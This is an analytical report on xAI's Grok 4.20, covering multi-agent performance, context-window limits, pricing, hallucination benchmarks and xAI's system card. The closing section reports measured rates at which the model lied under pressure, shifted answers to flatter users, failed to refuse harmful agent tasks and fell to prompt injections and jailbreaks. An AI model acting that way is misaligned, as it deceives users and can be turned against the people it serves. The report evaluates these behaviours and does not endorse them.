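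The team did worse in 12 of 13 valid comparisons and tied in the other. In the main analysis, it trailed by an average of 28 percentage points (95% confidence interval 12 to 44). In the two cases where the 45% rule predicted a benefit, the team trailed by 13 and 22 points. Without the token cap, the team at best tied, and it used 5.5 times as many tokens.

Part of this may be due to how that particular team was set up. The agent in charge never saw the descriptions of the database tools, and the database agent failed to follow its orders exactly for about three quarters of the changes it was told to make. Yang and Shi report the flaw and had built a fix, but had not run the full experiment with it, so I would not read much into the exact size of the gap. The team still only drew level using 5.5 times the tokens, which makes a weak case for teams in customer service.

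None of these experiments included Grok 4.20. The researchers mostly made their teams by giving ordinary models different instructions, whereas SpaceXSI describes its model as "optimized for orchestrating multiple agents". If xAI trained the model to divide work and combine findings, its agents could do better than the teams in these experiments. The experiments also measured success but not speed. Four agents can search at once, so a team may finish long research tasks sooner even if its answers are no better.

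Developers also can't easily spend the same tokens on one agent, because Grok 4.20's reasoning variant has no effort setting to make it think four times as long. They can instead send each part of the question to the reasoning variant in separate, ordinary requests, then ask it to combine the answers. This takes more programming, but developers can read every intermediate answer and use client-side tools.

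### Tests of the variant itself

The closest thing to a direct comparison is the ranking on Arena, where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. MUFG's *ArenaAI global ranking of top 40 AI language models* (2026), the bank's summary of the standings on 8 April, lists the reasoning variant seventh and the multi-agent variant ninth. An entry called "Grok 4.20 Beta1", whose variant is unclear from the name, was fourth. The gap between seventh and ninth is small and may be due to chance. The votes also measure which answer people prefer, and voters are unlikely to check every claim in a long research report. Even so, the ranking gives no sign that the multi-agent variant's answers were better.

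Other reports of Arena results mix up the variants. Arena's *March 2026* (2026) ranks "Grok 4.20 Beta Reasoning" seventh for search, eleventh for text and twenty-second for images. Aigazine gives the same three places to the multi-agent variant. Arena runs the ranking, so its label is more reliable, and the seventh place for search is not evidence for the multi-agent variant.

The published benchmark scores are even less reliable. Design for Online lists an Intelligence Index and six test scores for the multi-agent beta, and all seven figures match the reasoning variant's to the last decimal. Two separate sets of tests are unlikely to agree so exactly. The telecom test also normally requires the model to call the test program's own functions, which the multi-agent variant doesn't support. The site almost certainly copied the reasoning variant's results.

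Design for Online's later entry for the same model suggests this. In it, the site notes that the variant has no benchmark data and ranks it 315th of 556 models. The site had ranked it 14th of 523 with the borrowed scores.

Developers who are considering the variant will have to test it themselves. *Do More Agents Help?* (2026), which compares one agent with six types of team, offers a design they could copy, in which every system runs three times on the same tasks and tokens are recorded as well as accuracy. For Grok 4.20, developers could give the same research questions, with known answers, to the reasoning variant, to 4 agents and to 16, all with the same built-in tools. Fifty questions from past work would be enough to detect a gain as large as the one in financial analysis, but not a gain of three points.

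## The two-million-token context window

At launch, a single request to Grok 4.20 could hold two million tokens, which Artificial Analysis estimates at about 3,000 A4 pages of 12-point Arial. Grok 4's window of 256,000 tokens holds fewer than 400 such pages.

Artificial Analysis (2025) collected 92 company documents, totaling 1.48 million tokens, for a test of long-document reasoning. All of them would fit in one request to Grok 4.20, with about half a million tokens left over, while Grok 4 would need at least six requests.

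The context window only determines how much text the model accepts, so the model can take in all 92 documents and still miss the relevant figure.

### Why long prompts are hard

Long prompts cost more, and xAI now also bills them at a higher rate per token. Costs build up quickly with agents because each step normally resends the whole conversation. An agent that adds 10,000 tokens at each of 50 steps ends with a 500,000-token prompt but has processed 12.75 million input tokens in total.

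Long prompts also take longer to process, and the model can't begin its answer until it has processed the prompt. In the standard design for language models, attention lets each token draw on every earlier one, so a prompt of *n* tokens involves about *n*²/2 pairs of tokens. A prompt of two million tokens is about 8 times as long as one of 256,000, but it involves about 61 times as many pairs. Some models skip most of the pairs to save work. Grok 4.20 may do the same, which would make its delay grow more slowly, but xAI has not published its architecture.

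Accuracy is harder to predict than cost or delay. The traditional "needle in a haystack" test hides one sentence in a long text and asks the model for it, often with a question that shares words with the sentence. If a report contains "Hartmann closed its Lyon plant", it is easy to answer "Which plant did Hartmann close?" and harder to answer "Which suppliers have shut a factory in France?" Chroma, a company that makes search databases for AI applications, points to tests of the second kind in which performance drops significantly. It notes that models usually do well on the traditional test, which has led people to think long prompts are largely a solved problem.

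Two other kinds of task get harder as the text grows. One is noticing that something is missing, such as a termination clause that appears in every contract but one. The other is picking the right passage from several similar ones, such as the third of five versions of a delivery schedule. Both are common in office work, and a longer prompt usually contains more near-duplicates that the model can mistake for the right passage.

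xAI's own products reflect these problems. In May 2026 it released a feature called Context Compaction, which shrinks a long conversation before the developer sends it back to the model. SpaceXSI's release notes promise lower cost, a faster start to the answer and "sharper responses on long agent loops". If a shorter version of the same conversation gives sharper responses, filling the window has a price in quality as well as money.

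### Test results at 100,000 tokens

The Artificial Analysis test, AA-LCR, has 100 questions about 30 sets of documents, which include company reports, legal documents, academic papers and government consultations. The model receives a whole set, about 100,000 tokens on average, and has to combine information from several documents to reach an answer that none of them states directly. A typical task is to compare financial figures from several companies' reports.

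People find this hard too. Individual testers working from the same documents usually got 40% to 60% of the questions right on their first attempt, although every question was answered correctly by at least one tester.

Grok 4.20 scored 59% with reasoning and 18% without it, according to Design for Online's copy of the March results. This 41-point gap is wider than on any of the six tests in the earlier table. The questions require the model to find several figures and then work something out from them, which is hard to do without writing out intermediate steps.

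Lack of reasoning doesn't fully explain such a low score. When Artificial Analysis introduced the test in August 2025, it reported that OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason, did better than some well-known reasoning models. The lowest score in those results was 14%. Grok 4.20 without reasoning scored not far above that, although its context window is twice the size of GPT-4.1's.

Reasoning also adds little to the price of a question about a long document. At launch, a 100,000-token prompt cost 20 cents with either variant, and 10,000 reasoning tokens would have added 6 cents. At the two scores above, each correct answer would have cost about 44 cents with reasoning and $1.11 without.

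The reasoning variant's 59% was still nine points below the 68% that Grok 4 scored in August 2025. On 100 questions, that difference could be chance, and details of the test may have changed since. But there is no sign here that xAI's models got better at understanding long documents as the context window grew.

The test also couldn't have shown how much the larger window helped, because its average prompt is a twentieth of two million tokens and Grok 4 could run it with a much smaller window. About two thirds of the benchmark's documents would fit into Grok 4.20's launch window at once. The current version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-LCR v1.1*, also stops at 100,000 tokens. The best model now scores 88.7% on it, though that score isn't directly comparable with those from March.

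Some benchmarks use longer texts. *LongBench Pro* (2026) has 1,500 English and Chinese samples of up to 256,000 tokens, about an eighth of the launch window. *LongBench v2* (2024) has 503 multiple-choice questions about texts of 8,000 to 2 million words. At the usual ratio of words to tokens, the longest would be about 2.7 million tokens, more than Grok 4.20 can accept. Few, if any, published results test Grok 4.20 at several hundred thousand tokens, so the 59% is weak evidence of how it would handle 3,000 pages.

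A developer who needs very long prompts can test the model with questions whose answers are known, starting with only the documents that contain those answers. The developer then adds other documents until the prompt reaches 100,000 tokens, then 500,000, then a million, and records where accuracy starts to fall. The added documents should resemble the relevant ones, because adding novels to a set of contracts would make the right passage too easy to spot.

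Often a task doesn't require filling the window. To find the contract without a termination clause, a program can ask the model about each contract separately and collect the answers. This uses almost the same number of input tokens, since only the question is repeated, and each prompt is short enough for the model to handle well. The large window is more useful when the documents must be compared, for example to find two contracts that grant the same exclusive rights to different buyers.

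### Rate limits can bind first

Providers also limit how many tokens a customer can use per minute, and this limit can be lower than the context window. Google Cloud listed a context length of 2,000,000 tokens for both the reasoning and non-reasoning variants, with a default quota of 540,000 input tokens per minute. A full prompt would have used nearly four minutes' quota, so the largest practical prompt was about 800 pages unless Google raised the quota.

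The quota also slows long-running agents. Once the agent in the earlier example has built up a prompt of 500,000 tokens, it can take only about one step a minute on Google Cloud, however fast the model is.

xAI's own limits are more generous. Its pages for the reasoning and non-reasoning variants list 10 million tokens a minute, enough for five prompts of two million tokens. The multi-agent variant's limit of 2.5 million is enough for only one.

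The multi-agent variant may be able to take even less, since xAI seems to count shared text again for each agent that reads it. If all four agents read the whole prompt and the rate limit counts tokens the same way, a 625,000-token prompt would use up the minute's allowance. With 16 agents, a prompt of about 156,000 tokens would do the same. Oracle's limit for this variant appears to be lower still, at 200,000 tokens a minute, although Oracle's description is unclear and lists a context window of a million tokens.

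Some resellers also set a smaller window. Microsoft lists both single-agent variants of Grok 4.20 with a window of 262,000 tokens, about an eighth of xAI's two million and only slightly more than Grok 4 had on xAI's own API. It limits each answer to 8,192 tokens. It gave Grok 4.1 Fast a window of only 128,000 tokens, although xAI sold that model with two million.

### From two million tokens to one million

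xAI later halved the window in its own documentation. At launch, according to Aigazine, xAI's pricing page listed two million tokens for all three variants. An unofficial copy of xAI's API sales page, *The Next Frontier of Enterprise AI*, still had that figure for the reasoning and non-reasoning variants on 31 March 2026. By 30 May, xAI's page for the reasoning variant listed one million. Archived pages show the same figure for the non-reasoning variant on 3 June and for the multi-agent variant on 26 July, though xAI may have changed either of them earlier.

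For the reasoning variant, the change came between 31 March and 30 May, likely with the release of Grok 4.3 on 30 April. OpenRouter lists Grok 4.3 with a window of one million tokens, at $1.25 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens. The 30 May page for Grok 4.20 has the same window and prices, so xAI may have changed the older model to match the new one.

xAI did not explain the change in its release notes, which run to 2 November and have no entry for it. They are only one channel, and xAI may have told customers by email or on X.

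Other companies continued to list two million:

| Source | Variant | Date | Context window |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Reasoning | 30 May 2026 | 1 million |
| Google Cloud | Reasoning and non-reasoning | 30 May and 26 July 2026 | 2 million |
| xAI | Reasoning | 13 August 2026 | 1 million |
| OpenRouter | Reasoning and non-reasoning | 12 November 2026 | 2 million |
| Artificial Analysis | Reasoning and non-reasoning | 1 December 2026 | 2 million |

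Cloudflare also lists two million for the multi-agent variant. OpenRouter's *SpaceXAI* (2026) and Artificial Analysis both show the reduced price next to the old window, so these listings may not all be simply out of date. Someone, or some automatic process, updated the price and left the window unchanged. Perhaps xAI's servers still accept longer prompts than its documentation states. Artificial Analysis has marked the model as deprecated and tests it less often, so an old figure could easily remain there.

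For anyone buying directly from xAI, one million tokens is the safer limit to plan around. A longer prompt might still work, but xAI no longer promises that it will. To stay within that limit, the 92 company documents, which total 1.48 million tokens, would now have to be split across two requests.

Customers of xAI's cheaper models lost the larger window at about the same time. On 15 May, xAI retired Grok 4 Fast and Grok 4.1 Fast, which both had two-million-token windows, and began sending their requests to Grok 4.3. Grok 4.3 accepts only a million tokens, so a program that sends 1.5 million at a time has to be changed. xAI's notice, *Grok Model Retirement on May 15, 2026*, nevertheless tells developers that they don't need to change their code "to avoid breakage". It lists the million-token window among the new model's attractions but doesn't mention that the old one was twice as large.

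xAI has since gone further in the same direction. Grok 4.6, released in August, and Grok 4.7, released in September, both have windows of 500,000 tokens. That is about 750 pages, a quarter of what xAI offered with Grok 4.20 in March.

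## What a request costs

At launch, Grok 4.20's advertised price of $2 per million tokens applied only to prompts of up to 200,000 tokens, a tenth of its two-million-token window. For longer prompts, xAI charged twice as much for every token, so a prompt that filled the window cost about $8.

### The price list in March 2026

All three variants had the same prices per million tokens:

| Type of token | Prompts up to 200,000 tokens | Longer prompts |
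|---|---|---|
| Input | $2.00 | $4.00 |
| Cached input | $0.20 | $0.40 |
| Output, including reasoning | $6.00 | $12.00 |

xAI has since changed the prices on its own pages, so the best record of the long-prompt rates is a reseller's page, LLM Gateway's *Grok 4.20 Multi-Agent Beta (0309)*. The listing has been inactive since 27 March 2026, about a month before xAI cut its prices. Optimizely's *Grok 4.20 Reasoning*, a page from a marketing software company, has the same six figures for the reasoning variant as sold through Google Cloud. The two pages share a layout and may run on the same software, so they aren't fully independent. But xAI's current prices also double at 200,000 tokens, and there is little reason to doubt that the launch prices did too.

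Cached input is text that xAI has recently processed and can reuse. Suppose a lawyer's program asks two questions about the same 150,000 tokens of contracts and gets 2,000 output tokens each time. At launch, the first question cost 30 cents for input and 1.2 cents for output. If the contracts were still in the cache, the second cost 3 cents for input and the same amount for output as the first. Caching only works for text that matches an earlier prompt from the start, because changing a token affects the processing of everything after it. Putting the contracts first and the question last therefore lets the program reuse the cached contracts when the question changes.

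Built-in tools cost extra. xAI's *Pricing* currently lists web search, code execution and attached-file search at $5 per 1,000 calls, and searches of a stored document collection at $2.50. Tools on a remote MCP server have no fee beyond the tokens they add. xAI cut its tool fees by up to half in November 2025, to at most $5 per 1,000 successful calls, according to SpaceXSI's release notes. An AWS listing for xAI's API gives a price of $10 for attached files, which may predate that cut.

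Searching X has become harder to budget for. The AWS listing shows a price of $5 per 1,000 searches, but xAI's price page now lists $5 per 1,000 posts retrieved, including any posts that those posts quote or reply to. A search that returns 20 posts would cost half a cent at the first rate and 10 cents at the second. The release notes have no entry for the change.

Developers who can wait for their answers now pay 20% less for every type of token on all three variants. xAI's *Batch API* describes a service that queues requests instead of answering them immediately, and most finish within 24 hours. xAI opened the service in January 2026 and added support for tools on 15 March, five days after Grok 4.20 came out. The discount may have been different in March, because the 20% figure comes from a page that lists Grok 4.7 and so dates from late September at the earliest.

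The online shop's 10,000 daily complaints would suit this service. If each took 400 input tokens and 5 output tokens, the non-reasoning variant would have cost $8.30 a day at launch prices, or $6.64 with the 20% discount.

Before any such discount, the cost of a request is

bill = uncached input × input rate + cached input × cached rate + (answer tokens + reasoning tokens) × output rate + tool calls × fee.

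The developer knows roughly how long the prompt is before sending it, but learns the cost of reasoning and tool calls only afterwards, because the model determines how much it reasons and how often it calls a tool.

### The jump at 200,000 tokens

Many people would expect the higher rate to apply only to tokens beyond the first 200,000, as a higher tax band applies only to income above a threshold. But xAI charges it "for all tokens in the request", including the output. At launch prices, with 2,000 output tokens and nothing cached:

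| Prompt | Input | Output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 199,000 tokens | 39.8 cents | 1.2 cents | $0.41 |
| 201,000 tokens | 80.4 cents | 2.4 cents | $0.83 |

The second prompt is 1% longer and costs twice as much. A developer whose prompt is just above the threshold can save about half the cost by shortening it to below the threshold. Removing 11,000 tokens from a prompt of 210,000 would have reduced the bill from 86 cents to 41, although those tokens accounted for only 4 cents of it.

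Splitting a long prompt also halves its input cost. The 92 company documents in Artificial Analysis's long-document test total 1.48 million tokens. At launch, sending them in one request would have cost $5.92, while eight requests of 185,000 tokens each would have cost $2.96 in total. Splitting works for questions about one document at a time, but not for comparing documents in different batches.

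For agents, caching makes a bigger difference than the threshold. The prompt of the 50-step agent described earlier grows by 10,000 tokens a step, so the higher rate applies from step 20 onwards. At launch prices, the input would have cost about $47 without caching, or about $6 if everything except the newest 10,000 tokens had come from xAI's cache at every step. Changing something near the start of the prompt at every step, such as a line with the current time, could lose most of that saving.

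For the multi-agent variant, xAI adds up the input of all the agents, and this total can be much longer than each agent's own prompt. The price page doesn't specify which of the two has to reach the 200,000-token threshold. A developer can find out by comparing the charge for one large request with both sets of rates.

### Two multi-agent bills

Cloudflare's published sample responses include what xAI charged for each request, so readers can check the charges against the price list. All the requests used four agents. By the time Cloudflare made them, around midnight UTC on 1 May 2026, xAI had cut its prices to $1.25 for input and $2.50 for output. Cached input still cost $0.20.

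One request was for the three laws of thermodynamics in a single line. It used 11,014 input tokens (8,448 of them cached) and 3,159 output tokens. The other was for the week's news about xAI in three bullet points. It used 98,165 input tokens (43,072 of them cached), 8,087 output tokens and 21 web searches. The table gives the cost of each part in cents.

| Part of the bill | Thermodynamics, as billed | Thermodynamics, launch rates | News, as billed | News, launch rates |
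|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncached input | 0.32 | 0.51 | 6.89 | 11.02 |
| Cached input | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Output | 0.79 | 1.90 | 2.02 | 4.85 |
| Web searches | 0 | 0 | 10.50 | 10.50 |
| Total | 1.28 | 2.58 | 20.27 | 27.23 |

The formula gives the amounts xAI charged, $0.0128 and $0.203, down to the last digit of xAI's billing unit. It does the same for Cloudflare's other three requests. xAI charges no separate fee for using several agents, so the extra cost comes entirely from the tokens and tool calls they use.

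SpaceXSI bills for all of these, whether they come from the leader agent or a sub-agent. The same question can therefore cost very different amounts on the three variants, even though their token prices are equal. At launch prices, an answer as long as the 455-token thermodynamics answer would have cost about 0.3 cents from the non-reasoning variant, about 0.9 cents from the reasoning variant with its usual thousand or so reasoning tokens, and 2.6 cents from four agents. For 100,000 such questions a month, that is roughly $270, $870 and $2,580.

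The news request cost 20 cents, and an estimate based on the length of the question and answer would have missed almost all of it. The 347-token answer cost less than a tenth of a cent. Search fees came to 10.5 cents, at half a cent per search. If nearly all of the uncached input came from search results, reading those results added about a third of a cent per search.

Even without tools, the cost of a request was hard to predict. Cloudflare's question about the moon cost 0.7 cents, and its request for three dishes in Tokyo cost 2.5 cents, although both asked for only two or three sentences. The difference came mostly from the reasoning, which was almost three times as long for the dishes. These are single runs, and the same question could cost more or less the next time. A developer who needs a monthly budget would have to run a sample of real requests and look at the most expensive ones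 as well as the average.

Caching reduced these bills. The saving was proportionally smaller for the news request, with only 44% of its input cached, because search results are usually new text. Average prices at OpenRouter in late November suggest that ordinary customers benefit from caching too. On its two routes to xAI, customers of the multi-agent variant paid an average of 52 and 64 cents per million input tokens, about half the list price of $1.25. For output, they paid an average of $1.97 and $1.43 instead of $2.50. Caching can't explain the lower output prices, and OpenRouter mentions discounts without giving details.

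### What a developer can control

The choice between 4 and 16 agents probably has the largest effect on a multi-agent bill. SpaceXSI warns that 16 agents use "significantly more tokens". If costs rose in proportion to the number of agents, the news summary that cost 20 cents in May would have cost about 81 cents with 16 agents. There is no published bill for 16 agents on the same question to check this against. Developers who don't need current information can also avoid search fees by leaving web search out of the list of tools.

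The `max_turns` setting limits how long the agents keep using tools, but not how many calls they make. xAI's *Tool Usage Details* recommends a value of 1 or 2 for quick lookups and 3 to 5 for balanced research. When an agent reaches the limit, it stops using tools and answers with what it has. Cloudflare set `max_turns` to 4 in its news request, and xAI still billed 21 searches. An agent can probably run several searches in one turn, and each of the four agents may have had four turns of its own. A developer who expected at most four searches would have budgeted 2 cents, but the 21 searches cost 10.5 cents.

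The output cap, `max_output_tokens`, doesn't limit most of the cost of a research request. Output was only 10% of the cost of the news request, so the cap would have had no effect on the other 90%, even if it counts the sub-agents' tokens. It is more useful for questions like the one on thermodynamics, where output was 62% of the cost. If the cap does count the sub-agents' tokens, setting it too low could stop the work before the leader writes an answer.

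The `usage` fields in the response give the number of tokens and tool calls a request used. In Cloudflare's responses, `output_tokens` already includes reasoning tokens, so a program that adds them again would count 5,863 output tokens for the thermodynamics question instead of 3,159. In the Google Cloud sample described earlier, `completion_tokens` leaves them out, so a program that handles both formats needs a separate rule for each.

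Since 30 April 2026, every xAI response has included the amount charged, which is the simplest way to check what a request cost. xAI's *Cost Tracking* explains that the field, `cost_in_usd_ticks`, counts in ten-billionths of a dollar. The thermodynamics question cost 127,946,000 ticks, or about 1.3 cents. The amount includes tool fees and any caching discount. It covers only that response, so a program has to add up the amounts to get the cost of a conversation. Vercel's software kit doesn't provide the figure, so developers who want it have to use another kit or read xAI's response directly.

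A program can use this field to avoid making another expensive request, but the request it describes has already finished. A developer who uses xAI's own SDK to receive the answer in pieces as the model generates it also gets a running total with each piece. The guide doesn't state that closing the connection partway through would stop the agents or the billing.

The account as a whole does have a firm spending limit. By default, xAI takes payment only from credits bought in advance and rejects requests once they run out. Customers can have xAI top up the balance automatically, with at most five top-ups in 24 hours and a monthly maximum that they choose. This protects a small company from a ruinous bill, but if one faulty research program uses up the credits, xAI also rejects requests from every other program on the account, including the one that answers the company's own customers.

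Unpredictable usage is also a problem with the newer Grok 4.7. Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues (2026) left it out of *Benchmarks in Leipzig*, a test of research-level mathematics, because they could not limit its tool use. A single test run had used more than 9 million input tokens.

Some charges are unrelated to the agents. Since June, developers have been able to pay double the token rates for priority processing, which moves a request ahead of others. xAI bills the higher rate only if the response confirms that the request got priority. It also charges 5 cents for a request in the Responses format that its filters reject before the model generates anything. That is almost four times what the thermodynamics question cost in May, so a public chatbot that passes on whatever its users type could run up charges for rejected requests.

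### The price cut

xAI cut the price of input by 37.5%, from $2 to $1.25, and the price of output by 58.3%, from $6 to $2.50. The price of cached input stayed the same. Long prompts still cost double, so a full prompt of one million tokens, the limit xAI now documents, costs $2.50.

xAI cut the prices at about the time it launched Grok 4.3 on 30 April 2026. That day, Artificial Analysis reported that Grok 4.3 was 37.5% cheaper than Grok 4.20 for input and 58.3% cheaper for output. Those figures are correct only if Grok 4.20 still cost $2 and $6. Cloudflare's first request finished shortly before midnight UTC on 1 May, and xAI billed it at the new prices. xAI therefore probably made the cut on one of those two days, though it may have done so slightly earlier if Artificial Analysis was using an old price list. The release notes don't mention the cut.

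How much a customer saved depended on what they were paying for. The thermodynamics question became 50% cheaper, since most of its cost was output. The news summary became only 26% cheaper, because search fees didn't change. The input cost of the 50-step agent with a well-filled cache would have fallen just 10%, from about $6.20 to $5.60, because most of it was for cached tokens. Artificial Analysis uses a standard mix of seven cached tokens to two uncached input tokens and one output token. For that mix, the average price per million tokens fell 44%, from $1.14 to $0.64.

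Artificial Analysis spent $395 running its Intelligence Index on Grok 4.3, the successor to Grok 4.20. That was about 20% less than it had spent on the April version of Grok 4.20 at the old prices, even though Grok 4.3 generated 44% more output tokens. After the price cut, the two models had equal prices, so Grok 4.20 was probably cheaper to run on the same tests, although it scored lower.

xAI went back to $2 and $6 with Grok 4.5 in July and has kept those prices for its flagship models since. It has also raised the price of cached input, which costs $0.50 per million tokens with Grok 4.7, two and a half times as much as with Grok 4.20. The newer flagships have no batch discount either. For a program that sends the same long text again and again, or one that can wait a day for its answers, the difference in cost is therefore larger than the two main prices suggest.

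## How often it invents answers, and what xAI's safety report measured

Grok 4.20 trailed the leading models on most tests when it came out, but it set a record on one that measures hallucinations, or made-up answers. It was less likely than any other model to make up an answer when it didn't have the correct one.

### How the test works

The record comes from AA-Omniscience, one of the ten tests in the Intelligence Index at the time. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from law and health to software engineering (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). An automated system running on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and discarded any that were too easy or ambiguous. Models answer from memory, without web search, and are told that admitting they don't know is better than giving a wrong answer.

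One question asks for the heating value of a type of coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct and "28.0" is wrong. If the model replies that it isn't certain, the question counts as not attempted. Another language model grades the answers.

If *c* answers are correct, *p* partly correct, *i* incorrect and *a* not attempted, then

accuracy = *c* / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

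hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)

Omniscience Index = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*).

Most tests give zero both for a wrong answer and for "I don't know", so a model loses nothing by guessing. The Omniscience Index subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one, so guessing raises a model's expected score only if the guess is more likely to be right than wrong.

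A model that declined every question would score 0 on the index, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested. Its hallucination rate would be 0%, although it would have shown no knowledge.

### Grok 4.20's results

The Decoder reported that the reasoning variant had a non-hallucination rate of 78% at launch, or a hallucination rate of 22%. Shortly before the launch, Artificial Analysis listed Claude 4.5 Haiku at 25%. It also listed two older Claude models at 0%, which must be a mistake. Jackson and colleagues give one of them, Claude 4.1 Opus, an accuracy of 36% and an index of 4.8, which imply a hallucination rate of 49%.

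In late April, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* results page listed the April version, v2, at 17% and the March version at 22%, the two lowest hallucination rates of any model.

Two later articles from Artificial Analysis make it possible to calculate v2's accuracy. The first, published when Grok 4.3 came out, said that Grok 4.3 had gained 8 points in accuracy over v2 and lost 8 in non-hallucination. The second, *SpaceXAI’s Grok 4.5 scores 54 to place fourth* (2026), gives Grok 4.3 an accuracy of 35% and a hallucination rate of 25%. That puts v2's accuracy at 27%, though rounding could put this off by a point, and its hallucination rate at 17%, which matches the published rate.

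A low hallucination rate doesn't mean a model can answer more questions correctly. Suppose one model gets 10 of 100 questions right and 9 wrong, and declines 81. It answered 9 of the 90 questions it didn't get right, so its rate is 10%. Another gets 82 right and 9 wrong, and declines 9, so its rate is 9 out of 18, or 50%. The second model's rate is five times as high, even though it gave the same number of wrong answers and about eight times as many right ones.

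Something similar happened between Grok 4.20 and its successors. The table converts the published percentages into answers per 1,000 questions.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Omniscience Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 390 | 390 | 220 | about 0 |
| Grok 4.20 v2 | 27% | 17% | 270 | 124 | 606 | about 15 |
| Grok 4.3 | 35% | 25% | 350 | 163 | 487 | 18 |
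| Grok 4.5 | 52% | 54% | 520 | 259 | 221 | 26 |

v2 gave less than a third as many wrong answers as Grok 4, but also 120 fewer right ones. Some of Grok 4's extra right answers may have been lucky guesses. Grok 4.5 gave about twice as many right answers as v2, and about twice as many wrong ones. Artificial Analysis notes that larger models commonly know more and are more confident in what they know. Musk says Grok 4.5 is three times the size of its predecessor.

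The newer models differ in how many questions they answer, but barely in how often those answers are right. Excluding partly correct answers, 69% of v2's answers were right, compared with 68% for Grok 4.3 and 67% for Grok 4.5. Users therefore have hardly more reason to trust an answer from Grok 4.20 than one from Grok 4.5.

### Who should prefer which model

The choice depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a declined question 0, and a wrong answer −*L*. Per 1,000 questions, v2 then scores 270 − 124*L* and Grok 4.5 scores 520 − 259*L*. Grok 4.5 scores higher until *L* reaches about 1.85. Once *L* passes about 2.2, both scores are negative, and the developer would be better off using neither model. So if a declined question is worth nothing, v2 is the right choice only when *L* is between about 1.85 and 2.2.

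That range widens if someone or something else can answer the questions a model declines. On a helpline where a pharmacist takes those questions, v2 would send the pharmacist as many as 606 of every 1,000 questions this hard and give 124 wrong answers. Grok 4.5 would send at most 221 and give 259 wrong answers. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models with less knowledge that decline readily may suit programs that can send a question to a search tool instead. Grok 4.5 is better for someone who can spot a wrong answer, such as a programmer who runs the suggested code straight away.

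Both models should make fewer mistakes on everyday questions, because the test's questions are meant to be ones only an expert could answer. But models are told in the test to admit what they don't know, and Grok 4.20 is good at following instructions. A developer who leaves that instruction out may see a higher rate of invented answers than the published one.

### How long the record lasted

xAI advertised Grok 4.20 as having the "lowest hallucination rate on the market". On this test, that was true in March and still true at the end of April, when v2 was ahead of xAI's own newer model, Grok 4.3.

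By about August, Grok 4.20 no longer had one of the three lowest rates. Artificial Analysis then listed MiniCPM5-1B at 1%, G9v3-3B at 12% and Command A+ at 14%. Judging by its name, MiniCPM5-1B has only about a billion parameters, while Grok 4.5 has 1.5 trillion. A model that small probably gets to 1% by declining to answer almost every question.

Google's Gemini 4 Argon beat v2 on both accuracy and hallucination rate, although Google had opened it only to selected users. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), published on 30 September, gives it an accuracy of 50% and a hallucination rate of 15%. Per 1,000 questions, that is 500 right answers and 75 wrong ones, so Argon was right 87% of the time when it gave an answer.

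In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put Argon at 4%, Google's newer Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%, and both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at 50%. These figures come from a new version of the test with 3,000 questions. Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, along with 600 that it had published, and warns that the new scores aren't directly comparable with the old ones. Argon's rate fell from 15% to 4% between the two versions, so the 15% is the fairer figure to compare with Grok 4.20 v2's rate, and the 4% doesn't show that Argon hallucinates a quarter as often. The fairer comparison is still slightly uncertain because Artificial Analysis (2026) also changed its grading models in August, though it reports little effect on overall scores.

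### The claim that agents cut hallucinations to 4.2%

All these results are for a single agent. Descriptions of the multi-agent system often include the claim that having agents check each other's work cut hallucinations from about 12% to 4.2%. This claim appears to have no primary source. xAI's system card contains neither number, and there is no published account of which questions xAI asked, how many agents took part or what counted as a hallucination.

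The numbers mean little without a definition. On AA-Omniscience, v2 answered 12% of all questions incorrectly, but its hallucination rate was 17% because that rate excludes the questions it got right. The same results can therefore produce either figure, though the match with the claim's 12% is probably a coincidence.

The idea itself is plausible, since a second agent may catch a mistake that the first one missed. But the nearest thing to a direct test in xAI's system card points the other way. For each question in Humanity's Last Exam, xAI asked Grok for an answer and a confidence level from 0% to 100%. It sorted the replies into ten groups by confidence and compared the average confidence in each group with the share of correct answers:

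calibration error = √( Σ (*n*/*N*) × (confidence − accuracy)² ),

where *n* is the number of replies in a group and *N* the total. If a model gave every answer with 80% confidence and got 60% of them right, its error would be 0.20.

The single agent's calibration error was 0.19, down from 0.58 for Grok 4. The team's was 0.26, so its stated confidence was a worse guide to whether it was right than the single agent's, possibly because agents become more confident when they agree, even if they share the same mistake. The card doesn't give the team's accuracy, so the team may still have got more answers right than the single agent.

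### The system card of 7 April

xAI dated its system card 7 April 2026, exactly four weeks after it opened the API. The card describes Grok 4.20 as publicly available through xAI's apps, and mentions the API only as one of the places where its usage policy applies.

The model card's tables contain 25 measures, but xAI reports only six of them for the multi-agent system: three on refusals in chat, two on flattery, and the calibration error. The card doesn't specify whether the team had 4 or 16 agents. It also has no separate results for the non-reasoning variant, whereas xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports most of its behavioural tests both with and without reasoning.

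The table combines the main results from the two cards. Lower is better in every row, and a dash means neither card has a figure.

| What xAI measured | Grok 4 | Grok 4.1, reasoning | Grok 4.20, one agent | Grok 4.20, multi-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful chat requests answered | – | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| The same, with a jailbreak from the user | – | 2% | 1% | 2% |
| Harmful agent tasks not refused (AgentHarm) | – | 14% | 30% | – |
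| Prompt injections that succeeded (AgentDojo) | – | 5% | 33% | – |
| Lies under pressure (MASK) | 43% | 49% | 27% | – |
| Answers changed to fit a user's mistake | 7% | 19% | 4% | 3% |
| Replies that shifted with the user's opinion | 36% | – | 35% | 38% |

In chat, Grok 4.20 refused almost all of xAI's several thousand harmful test requests. It refused nearly as often when faced with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals.

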